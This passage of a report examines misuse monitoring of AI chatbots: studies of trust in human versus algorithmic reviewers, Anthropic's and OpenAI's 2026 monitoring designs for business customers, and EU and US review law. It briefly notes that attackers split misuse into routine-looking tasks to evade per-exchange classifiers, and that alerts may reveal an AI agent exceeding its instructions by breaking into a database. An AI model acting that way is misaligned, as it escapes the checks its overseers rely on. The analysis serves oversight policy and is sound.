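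Participants then rated their satisfaction with the handling of the post, their trust in the decision-maker, whether it could be fair, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether Facebook should give it authority. These five ratings formed a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Contractors scored 0.8 higher than algorithms, but in a sample this small, a gap had to reach about 1.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. The study therefore doesn't show whether people regard ordinary paid moderators as more legitimate than software.

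At the end, participants compared all four directly. Some named more than one.

| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

People can evidently think an algorithm is impartial without trusting it. Half of the participants called the algorithm the most impartial of the four reviewers, yet it was nearly as likely as the contractor to be their least trusted. Those who distrusted the algorithm mostly said it lacked human understanding or performed badly, while those who distrusted contractors worried about one person's bias or the platform's agenda.

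This weakens the argument that any visible human reviewer will earn trust, because a provider's misuse reviewers resemble the contractors more than the expert panel. A company might gain more trust by explaining who its reviewers are and how it trains them than by saying that a person checked the case. It might also gain trust by using several reviewers, since 42% of participants said groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. However, adding reviewers also means that more strangers read users' private chats.

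Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement changed the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the scores for experts and algorithms. A user who thinks a ban was wrong is unlikely to accept it just because a person made it.

The result also depends on how clear the case is. Marie Ozanne and colleagues invited nearly 400 people to test what they believed was a new social media site. Over two days, participants saw harassing comments, some clear and some ambiguous, that had been flagged by an AI, other users or an unnamed source. Cornell University's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* reports that people doubted the AI more than the alternatives only when the comment was ambiguous. *Human vs. Machine*, a summary by Unitary, which sells moderation software, instead reports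 that people generally trusted the AI's decisions less than other users' decisions, and that ambiguity affected only whether they thought the system acted in users' interests. Neither account gives the size of the difference. The human moderators were fellow users, whom people may trust differently from a company's employees.

*When AI moderates online content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) found that, on average, participants trusted an AI moderator as much as a human one. The 676 participants saw posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts, and the experiment varied whether an AI, a person or both had classified each post. Participants who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted the AI more, while those who thought machines could not make subjective judgements trusted it less. A follow-up, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar,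 2022), linked these attitudes to individual differences, including how far participants distrust other people.

*Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation* (2021), an earlier experiment in several countries, did find a preference for people. It had predicted otherwise, but its participants considered humans more just than AI in every scenario except news recommendations. These studies may disagree because people have no fixed opinion of "AI moderation" and react to what they are told about the particular decision.

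As Unitary points out, participants in the three 2022 experiments judged decisions about other people's posts. Those posts were also already visible to others, so human moderation did not reduce anyone's privacy. An experiment on chatbots would ideally use the participants' own conversations.

### Being watched by software or by a person

In other experiments, participants were monitored themselves, or recalled or imagined being monitored. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, first asked 107 Americans to recall a time when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They then ran two experiments in which groups of students on video calls brainstormed ideas for a theme park while supposedly being monitored by either an AI or a research assistant. After three minutes, every group was told it was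 not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park.

In the last experiment, 814 Americans imagined working in a call centre where an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. Some read that the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and others that it was to give them feedback for their development.

| Experiment and measure | Monitored by AI | Monitored by a person |
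|---|---|---|
| Recalled experience: sense of autonomy, from 1 to 7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| First student experiment: criticised the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| First student experiment: ideas per student | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Second student experiment: criticised the monitoring | 12% | 0% |
| Second student experiment: ideas per student | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Second student experiment: sense of autonomy | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Call centre, evaluation: sense of autonomy | 2.5 | 2.9 |
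| Call centre, feedback: sense of autonomy | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The differences in autonomy were small for the recalled experiences and for evaluation in the call centre (about 0.3 standard deviations), and fairly large in the second student experiment (about 0.7). When the purpose was feedback, the difference was not statistically significant.

The second student experiment is better than the first, in which the research assistant joined the call briefly and spoke, while the AI appeared throughout and sent a written message. The second removed those differences, and the gaps in criticism and in ideas narrowed but remained. Only seven students in the second experiment criticised the AI, so the exact percentage means little.

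Schlund and Zitek suggest that people under algorithmic surveillance feel they must behave in particular ways to avoid being misread. They quote a student whose exams an AI monitored: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". A chatbot user might react similarly. A novelist who expects software to mistake a murder scene for a plan may avoid writing it, even if the software never flags anything. But this explanation did not account for how many ideas students produced, which their sense of autonomy did not predict. The AI may simply have distracted them.

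The same experiments complicate the privacy case for automation, which depends on people finding a human reader more intrusive than a program. Schlund and Zitek also measured how much students felt that the monitoring invaded their privacy. In the second student experiment, students felt more invaded by the AI, the same pattern as in the results for autonomy. However, the task involved ideas for theme park rides, and students might have preferred the AI if they had had to discuss something more intimate, such as an illness or a marriage.

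Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT. People who confide in a chatbot every day may feel differently about software that reads what they write, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with them.

### When people prefer a machine

People seem most willing to accept a machine observer when a human one might judge them. Schlund and Zitek cite research by Raveendhran and Fast, who found that people accepted behaviour-tracking devices more readily when the feedback came from an algorithm rather than a person. A smartwatch that counts steps, for example, does not judge its owner for being inactive. The same reasoning applies to the medical questions, sexual fantasies and other embarrassing things that people type into chatbots.

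The other attraction is perceived neutrality. The most common attitude in the written comments that Pan and colleagues collected was that algorithms don't apply their own beliefs or agenda. Someone who suspects moderators of political bias may therefore prefer software. However, 16% of participants were concerned that a platform could program its own biases into the algorithm.

People prefer a human judge when context matters and a mistake would hurt them. Schlund and Zitek connect this to the *illusion of transparency*, a well-known error in which people overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and intentions. A user who asked about poisons for a novel may feel sure that any human reader would see the purpose, but a reviewer with only the text and perhaps three minutes may miss it. People therefore prefer human reviewers partly because they expect an understanding that those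 reviewers may not have.

Misuse monitoring is difficult because the material is often embarrassing, which makes people prefer a machine reviewer, and the result may be a punishment, which makes them prefer a human one. A provider could partly address this by having software examine conversations and refuse harmful requests, and involving a person only when the company is considering a serious sanction or the user appeals.

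That arrangement cannot satisfy everyone. A company considering a police referral cannot ask the user's permission first, and some business customers object to any outside reader.

### Trust that a company has not earned

A provider could also win trust with a human reviewer who does nothing useful. Users who read the words "reviewed by our team" would have no way to tell. If those words made them trust the system more, they would be less likely to appeal, and so worse off than if they had remained suspicious.

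The experiments give some evidence that this could happen. Pan and colleagues assigned the decisions at random, so their imaginary experts were no better at moderation than their imaginary algorithm. The experts still scored higher, although participants knew almost nothing about them or their field. The students in Schlund and Zitek's experiments received the same scripted criticism from the AI and the person, yet one student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". In both cases, a label changed people's opinions even though the decisions were equally good.

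Visible software features can have the same effect. Molina and Sundar showed some participants the words that an AI had used to classify a post and let them suggest more. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people who added their own words trusted the AI as much as a human editor. The result does not show that their suggestions made the AI more accurate. A misuse monitor could not use this feature, because showing users the words that trigger it would help fraudsters and attackers avoid those words.

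Supporters of automation reply that a company should earn trust with evidence about how well its system works. It could publish error rates, let outsiders audit its decisions and offer appeals that can change them, without having staff routinely read flagged chats. EFF takes a similar view of automated moderation on social media, arguing that whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how companies design, train, implement and audit their systems, and that the public should not simply trust them. Iramina, Spencer-Smith and Yan found that platforms disclose very little about how accurate they believe their systems to be, and recommend binding disclosure rules.

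An audit still requires people to read some conversations, but far fewer. With two good automated stages, the hypothetical service described earlier produces about 1,810 flags a day, or 54,000 a month. Auditors who read a random 1,000 of a month's flags would find about 550 wrong, give or take 30. They would read less than 2% of the flagged conversations and still measure the share of wrong flags quite precisely.

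It would also be embarrassing to publish, because users would learn that more than half of the flags were mistaken, and they would be right not to trust a company that banned people on that basis. Published error rates are useful partly because they can reduce trust where a company has not earned it. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that users who learn more about what algorithms can really do may become more sceptical.

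Companies would have to choose the right figures. Counts of successful appeals do not show how many bans are wrong. An audit of flagged cases leaves out misuse that was never flagged, so a company could have a very low error rate by flagging only the most obvious cases.

It also matters who measures the error rate. The British respondents who were uncomfortable with companies setting their own standards would have little reason to accept a company's own figure. An outside auditor with the power to choose the sample, read the conversations and publish the result would come closer to the authority they asked for. Users would still have to accept that a stranger might read one of their chats, though the purpose would be to check the company.

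## Anthropic and OpenAI: monitoring business customers without reading their data

Some business customers cannot let outsiders read any of their exchanges. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties about who may see their clients' information, and many had arranged zero data retention so that their exchanges would not be stored. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that serious misuse was too hard to find if software checked each exchange separately and then deleted it. They disagreed at first about what to do instead, but by the autumn they had arrived at similar designs, in which software reads the exchanges and the customer's own staff investigate the alerts.

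### Why Anthropic wanted 30 days of traffic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and outputs from its most capable models, at the time Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 30 days. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models and overrode existing zero-data-retention agreements, though organisations could keep those agreements for older models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. OpenAI also keeps business customers' exchanges for up to 30 days by default, so the dispute was about the customers who had an exemption.

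Anthropic's reasons were Best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which criminals steal files and demand payment. Attackers can split espionage and extortion into tasks that each look routine. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added the theft of customers' login credentials to these reasons. A thief using a company's access key may send ordinary requests, in which case only a change in the account's behaviour reveals the theft.

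The espionage campaign of 2025 supports this argument. It would also have fit within a 30-day window, since at most about 24 days passed between the first confirmed activity and the end of the investigation. But one case cannot show that 30 days is the right length, because a patient attacker could spread the work over two months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues only for storage over "a meaningful period of time".

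Anthropic could have made a better case by running its detection software on the same stored traffic twice, once on each exchange separately and once across sessions and accounts, and publishing how much more misuse the second run found.

By default, no Anthropic employee could open the stored exchanges. A small set of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled route, and Anthropic gave a software flag as one example of a reason for access. Each time a reviewer opened an exchange, the system recorded it in a log that reviewers could not alter or suppress. Eligible organisations could also have audit logs of access and use their own encryption keys. These audit logs go further than the manager's approval that Microsoft requires on Azure, because a customer who has them should be able to find out that somebody has opened its exchanges.

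Anthropic deleted the exchanges after 30 days unless its software had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. It could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Customers who refused

The same article reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, chose not to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the questions.

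Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that they generally understood the security argument but still could not accept the data storage. A business that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many of these companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug safety reports.

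A law firm that cannot let outsiders read its data might accept having the data stored if only software examines it. This would help the ARC Prize Foundation less, because its questions would still be on someone else's servers.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt a similar rule. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

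### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the two conversations might reveal an attack.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a different remedy, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for patterns across related exchanges without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

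*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the technology consultancy Convective, explains the steps set out in OpenAI's guide for customers. When a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and output and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are but no copies. If the customer has switched on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record.

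When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the suspected activity, which they can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer that thinks the alert is wrong can investigate with its own records and can show OpenAI the relevant exchanges as part of an appeal. OpenAI's staff then read the text at the customer's request, much as AI Dungeon's staff do when a player disputes a rating.

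The one exception is an image that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, even when the customer has zero data retention, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases.

Storing only referred and sampled exchanges keeps less data than Anthropic's rule required, but it could make the system worse at its main task of finding patterns among exchanges that look harmless separately. If the sampling rule picked 1% of requests at random, and an attacker asked Houze's two questions without triggering a classifier, the chance that both questions would be stored is 1 in 10,000. That chance would be much higher if OpenAI sampled whole accounts, or if its classifiers referred anything even slightly suspicious. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying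 that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something from earlier.

OpenAI has also reserved a way back to human review. Its developer documentation, as of 23 November, allows it to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models, if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It can then do one of two things:

- Under *Private Retention*, OpenAI stores the exchanges in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it.
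- Under *Safety Retention*, which OpenAI may impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep exchanges that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them.

Its promise that no employee will read customers' exchanges therefore holds only while OpenAI does not suspect something serious.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was preparing to soften its own rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Security chiefs from eight members of a financial industry group had worked on it for months, so the design probably predates OpenAI's preview. Competition may still have affected when Anthropic announced it.

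Under this system, the customer keeps the stored exchanges in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack tools or biological weapons. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case and can investigate using the stored exchanges. An alert may also reveal that an AI agent has exceeded its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

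Anthropic was promoting a product that does without its own reviewers, but it conceded in the same announcement that "a person looking at a flag still adds value", because people can pick out the genuine cases and dismiss the rest. It published no figures on how much value a person adds. Customers had not asked Anthropic to abolish human review, and many wanted it done by their own employees, who were already trained and cleared to see the material.

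Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is therefore weak evidence that automation can replace human reviewers. It moves the reviewing from Anthropic's staff to the customer's, at the customer's expense. The announcement does not require customers to open their alerts promptly, or at all.

The work may take little time but be discouraging. Imagine a bank that vets its staff and sends 100,000 exchanges a day, of which only one in a million is misuse. With two automated stages as good as those in the earlier invented service, its security team would receive about ten false flags a day and a correct one about every twelve days. At three minutes each, the flags would take half an hour a day. But the team would dismiss more than 120 flags for every real case, and people miss things under those conditions. Anthropic's alerts concern patterns across many exchanges, so the real numbers will differ, but a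 team at one careful company will still see less misuse than a central team that works for thousands of customers.

A small company may have no security team to receive the alerts. Under the September plan, a customer could choose separately whether to have its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review by Anthropic. A small company could presumably decline the fully automated review and let Anthropic's staff check the flags.

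Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days of storage as the standard for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, although a CX Today headline said Anthropic had dropped its storage requirement. The temporary exemption for eligible customers is meant for their own internal applications, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse.

### One alert, three systems

Suppose an engineer at a bank spends two weeks looking for weaknesses in the bank's payment system, with the bank's permission. The engineer asks the AI model in a dozen separate sessions about known flaws, remote access and what security tools can detect. Monitoring software raises an alert for a possible attack, which is a false positive.

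Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, one of its approved reviewers could read the flagged exchanges. If the engineer had mentioned the authorised test in one of them, the reviewer could dismiss the flag. Otherwise the reviewer would have to ask the bank, since an attacker can also claim to be authorised.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff would see only that the alert concerned cyberattacks and how severe it was, which is too little to tell a test from a crime. The bank could settle the matter quickly by calling the engineer's manager, but OpenAI might already have restricted the account. The bank would then have to appeal, and perhaps share some of the text it wanted to keep private.

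With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert would go straight to the bank's security team, which may have ordered the test. The team could close the case without showing Anthropic anything.

The bank's staff are the best judges of this alert under all three systems, because they know who the engineer is and what the engineer's job is, while a provider's reviewer has only the text. A language model might clear the alert as well as a person would if it also had information from outside the conversation, such as the bank's list of authorised tests.

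However, Anthropic may never learn that its software was wrong. If a hundred banks dismiss the same kind of false alarm, the classifier remains unchanged. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the stored exchanges to train its models or classifiers. It could ask customers to report how many alerts they confirmed and how many they dismissed. Anthropic could then calculate the share of its alerts that were correct without seeing any text, though customers might be reluctant to report the confirmed ones.

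### If the customer is the wrongdoer

Now suppose the same alert is correct. Much depends on who is behind it.

If a thief has stolen the bank's access key, the bank has a strong reason to act. Its security team can cancel the key within minutes and check what else the thief has accessed. Alerting the bank directly is probably the fastest response, because a reviewer at Anthropic would have to open the case before contacting the bank.

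A dishonest employee is a harder case. The bank can identify and dismiss the person, and it has records that no AI company will see. But if the employee was attacking another business, the bank may prefer to handle the matter quietly, and the victim might never find out.

If the customer is a criminal enterprise, an alert sent only to the customer warns the criminals that their misuse has been noticed. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether it also receives the alerts, or what it would do if a customer ignored one. Its classifiers still check each exchange as it happens, but Anthropic introduced storage because such checks miss misuse spread across many exchanges.

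OpenAI is in a better position because its own staff receive the category and severity of each alert. They can suspend the customer without its cooperation, but without knowing what it wrote. They could impose Safety Retention and read what the classifiers flag from then on, but they would have to notify the customer in writing, and it would then know it was under suspicion. Earlier evidence would be in the customer's own storage. OpenAI's index might show that a record had disappeared, but would not contain the text.

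| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stored text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged exchanges | Category and severity of the alert | No prompts or outputs |
| Who can recognise the authorised test | Anthropic's reviewer, if the text makes it clear | The bank | The bank |
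| Who can act on an alert about a criminal customer | Anthropic, after reading the exchanges | OpenAI, without reading the exchanges | Not explained in the announcement |

Anthropic's original rule was therefore the most useful against a criminal customer, because the company's staff could read the exchanges, ban the account and give the police evidence. According to Gogia, the two companies disagreed at that stage about who should handle a case: Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to handle the case and the provider to have only the alert.

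How much this gap matters depends on which customers the companies approve. Both approve customers individually, and a large bank with its own regulators is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But Anthropic also allows some products built on Claude to offer zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's approval is weaker evidence about the final user when more sellers stand between them.

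### "Our staff cannot see it" and "our software cannot see it"

Both companies promise that their employees will not read the text, but they make no such promise about their software. No company that monitors for misuse could, because a classifier needs readable text to judge what a request is about. The system therefore has to decrypt the text first, wherever it is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not explaining this in their announcements.

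The AI model must also process a readable prompt to answer it, so customers of any ordinary AI service already trust the provider's software with their text. The new systems add two risks. A second program reads the text, and a copy is kept for up to 30 days, during which a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Under the new designs, some of their text would be kept, though in their own storage.

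Customer-held encryption keys reduce these risks but do not remove them. The monitoring software can read the data only if the customer lets it use the key. A dishonest engineer at the provider could then try to change the software so that it copied text into the alerts. The promise that staff will not read customer data therefore depends on the controls on what the software does and who can change it.

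OpenAI is working on ways to prove this to outsiders. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes combining encryption with two techniques. In *confidential computing*, special hardware isolates data while a program is using it, so even the people who run the machine cannot see it. In *remote attestation*, the hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running, which a customer can check before releasing a key. Together, these techniques could let customers test a promise about employees' access to their data.

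But attestation proves only that an approved program is running. Someone must still examine the program, confirm that its alerts do not leak text, and repeat this after each update. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges. Appeals and incidents are also when a company is most likely to want a person to read the text.

Amazon operates Anthropic's safeguards on Bedrock, whose terms changed repeatedly that year, and Google operates them on its own cloud. The data never leaves the cloud company's environment. Customers there have to trust Amazon's or Google's controls as well as the quality of Anthropic's detection.

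### Rollout and audits

According to Convective, OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing in phases from 22 September to API customers, who connect their own software to its models. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, Bloomberg reported. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper in September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

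Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had reached public beta by 24 November. Eligible organisations can use it directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with support on Microsoft's Foundry platform still to come. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced how many customers have switched, how many alerts they have received or how many of those were correct.

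Neither company had published an independent audit when DeepLearning.AI compared the two designs in late summer, and none seems to have appeared since. An auditor would have two different things to check. The first is privacy, which means confirming that employees cannot access the text and that alerts contain none of it. A security firm could test this by inspecting the code, the access controls and a sample of alerts.

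It is harder to establish whether the monitoring works when nobody at the provider may read the traffic. Customers could do some of the testing themselves. A bank's security team could agree with Anthropic on a harmless simulated attack, spread it over three weeks and several accounts, and see whether a Safety Case arrives. If 20 banks each ran ten such tests and pooled the results, they would have a first estimate of the share of those kinds of attack that the system catches, without any outsider reading a real exchange.

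## Laws that require or reward review by a person

Anthropic and OpenAI let some business customers decide whether anyone reads an alert. Legislators and judges have sometimes made that decision instead, though rarely with chatbots in mind. European law requires human involvement when social media users complain about a sanction, and requires that people be able to overrule certain AI systems. In the United States, whether the police need a warrant to open a flagged file can depend on whether an employee has already looked at it.

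### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

If Reddit suspends a user in Spain for breaking its rules, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Reddit must lift the suspension if the complaint shows it was unwarranted. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

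This requirement covers the complaint but not the original suspension, which software can still impose without review by a person. The article also doesn't specify how much the staff must do. A reviewer who reads the complaint and the user's posts clearly meets the requirement, but a platform might argue that a supervisor who approves a long list of the software's proposed answers does too.

A company could afford the more thorough version of human review. Anthropic's users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 19,900 hours, or about 20 full-time reviewers for six months. At 15 minutes each, it would take about 100 reviewers.

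A user who loses the complaint can go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing. The body resembles the outside authority that people in Britain told pollsters they wanted, except that its decisions don't bind the platform.

Someone banned from an AI chatbot probably has none of these rights. Article 20 applies only to online platforms, and not to most small companies. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, whereas chatbot conversations are normally private. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) conclude that ChatGPT prompts don't meet this definition, even when a user shares a conversation through a link. But they argue that public custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build and publish for others,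 do meet it. If they are right, OpenAI might have to provide a human decision to the creator of a banned recipe assistant, but not to someone banned over a private chat.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can search the web, while Reddit and Roblox are platforms because their users publish content. On a plain reading, the designation therefore doesn't extend Article 20 to ChatGPT.

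The status of ordinary chats is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its European users, and that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks of its service, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. If these duties apply to ordinary chats, they could produce better evidence about monitoring than Article 20 would.

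Two other DSA articles may matter more to the dispute. One of them, Article 15, requires online services, except small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If regulators apply it to ChatGPT's misuse monitoring, OpenAI would have to disclose figures that AI companies have mostly not published.

Article 18 requires a company that stores users' information to tell the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime need only be "likely to take place", which is a lower threshold than the imminence test OpenAI used in June 2025. The article would not have covered a user in Canada, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse say it should, because ChatGPT stores prompts at users' request. Other scholars they cite object that the model, not the user, produces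 the text. The duty begins only when the company "becomes aware" of suspicious information, and Article 18 doesn't specify whether a flag that nobody has opened counts as awareness.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but of "high-risk" AI systems rather than of the people who use them. According to National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

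Take a bank that uses an AI model to score loan applications. European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the loan officer overseeing the model must be able to do:

- understand what the model can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its scores correctly, and stay alert to the temptation to rely on them too much;
- disregard, override or reverse a score;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

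Nothing in this list requires an AI company to read its users' prompts. The bank could comply fully even if nobody at the model's developer ever saw an exchange. A chatbot provider could have staff read every flagged conversation and still do nothing that Article 14 requires. A classifier that screens prompts for misuse doesn't obviously belong to any of the high-risk groups listed above, although a police system that ranked referrals from AI companies might.

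The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act makes exceptions for policing and border control, even though a wrong match there can do a great deal of harm. Legislators could also require two reviewers for the most serious sanctions against chatbot users, since two people who decide independently are less likely to make the same mistake than a reviewer and the software that sent the case.

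None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### Can people do what these laws ask?

The best-known criticism of such rules comes from the legal scholar Ben Green. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, an ability people have not shown. In experiments, people often miss the algorithm's errors or overrule it when it is right.

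Green argues that the policies can then do harm, because a government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm more easily if it can point to a person who checks the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's seller can blame that person, who may have had only a few minutes to check the result and little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

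This criticism applies especially to rules against "solely" automated decisions, because a company can satisfy them by adding a person who approves everything. Article 20(6) of the DSA uses that word but also requires qualified staff. This makes it somewhat stronger, though a qualified person can also approve everything.

Green's argument applies better to some misuse decisions than to others. Many of the algorithms Green had in mind predict outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the overseer cannot look up the answer. Someone reviewing a flag for phishing can read the email the user asked for and see whether it impersonates a bank. But someone reviewing a user who writes about shootings has to predict whether the user will carry one out. Green's doubts are therefore strongest for police referrals, the decision people most want a human to be responsible for.

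Defenders of human review can reply that Green has described bad oversight, and that reviewers with real authority, enough time and tested competence would do better. The EU has accepted part of this argument. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose and support overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

The law doesn't mention review time. The hypothetical service with two good automated stages needed 12 reviewers to spend three minutes on each flag. If it cut the team to four, each flag would get about a minute, but the reviewers would have the same training and power to overrule the software. A regulator could argue that "support" includes time, but a company could dispute that more easily than a minimum time written into the law.

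Article 26 doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseers catch errors, either. A company could test them with planted cases, and regulators could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the company had published the results. This would be close to Green's proposal, which would require an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and then win public approval, before using an algorithm. Anyone who defends human review but insists that reviewers' competence be tested therefore accepts much of Green's argument.

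Green's charge that oversight excuses bad software is less convincing against the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act has separate requirements, including for accuracy, data quality and cybersecurity, and that overseers deal with the remaining risks. A provider cannot legally make up for an inaccurate system by appointing someone to watch it. No comparable law sets an accuracy standard for misuse classifiers, so a human reviewer could more easily become an excuse for an inaccurate classifier.

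### When police open a file nobody has viewed

American law gives users no general right to human review of a ban from a chatbot, but it can reward a company for having an employee review content. The clearest example is the law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The duty starts when a company has actual knowledge of the material, and a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined. The law does not require companies to search for the material.

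Many do so voluntarily, by matching the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of users' files against those of known images. A program can make the match and send the report without anyone opening the file, so the first person to look at it may be a police officer. Courts disagree about whether that officer needs a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Under the *private search doctrine*, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant to go further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside again. The Supreme Court allowed the agents' search. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, and its employees read the suggestive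 labels but did not watch the films. Agents then projected the films without a warrant, and the Court ruled that they had gone too far. A file with a hash match could be compared to either the opened parcel or the labelled film.

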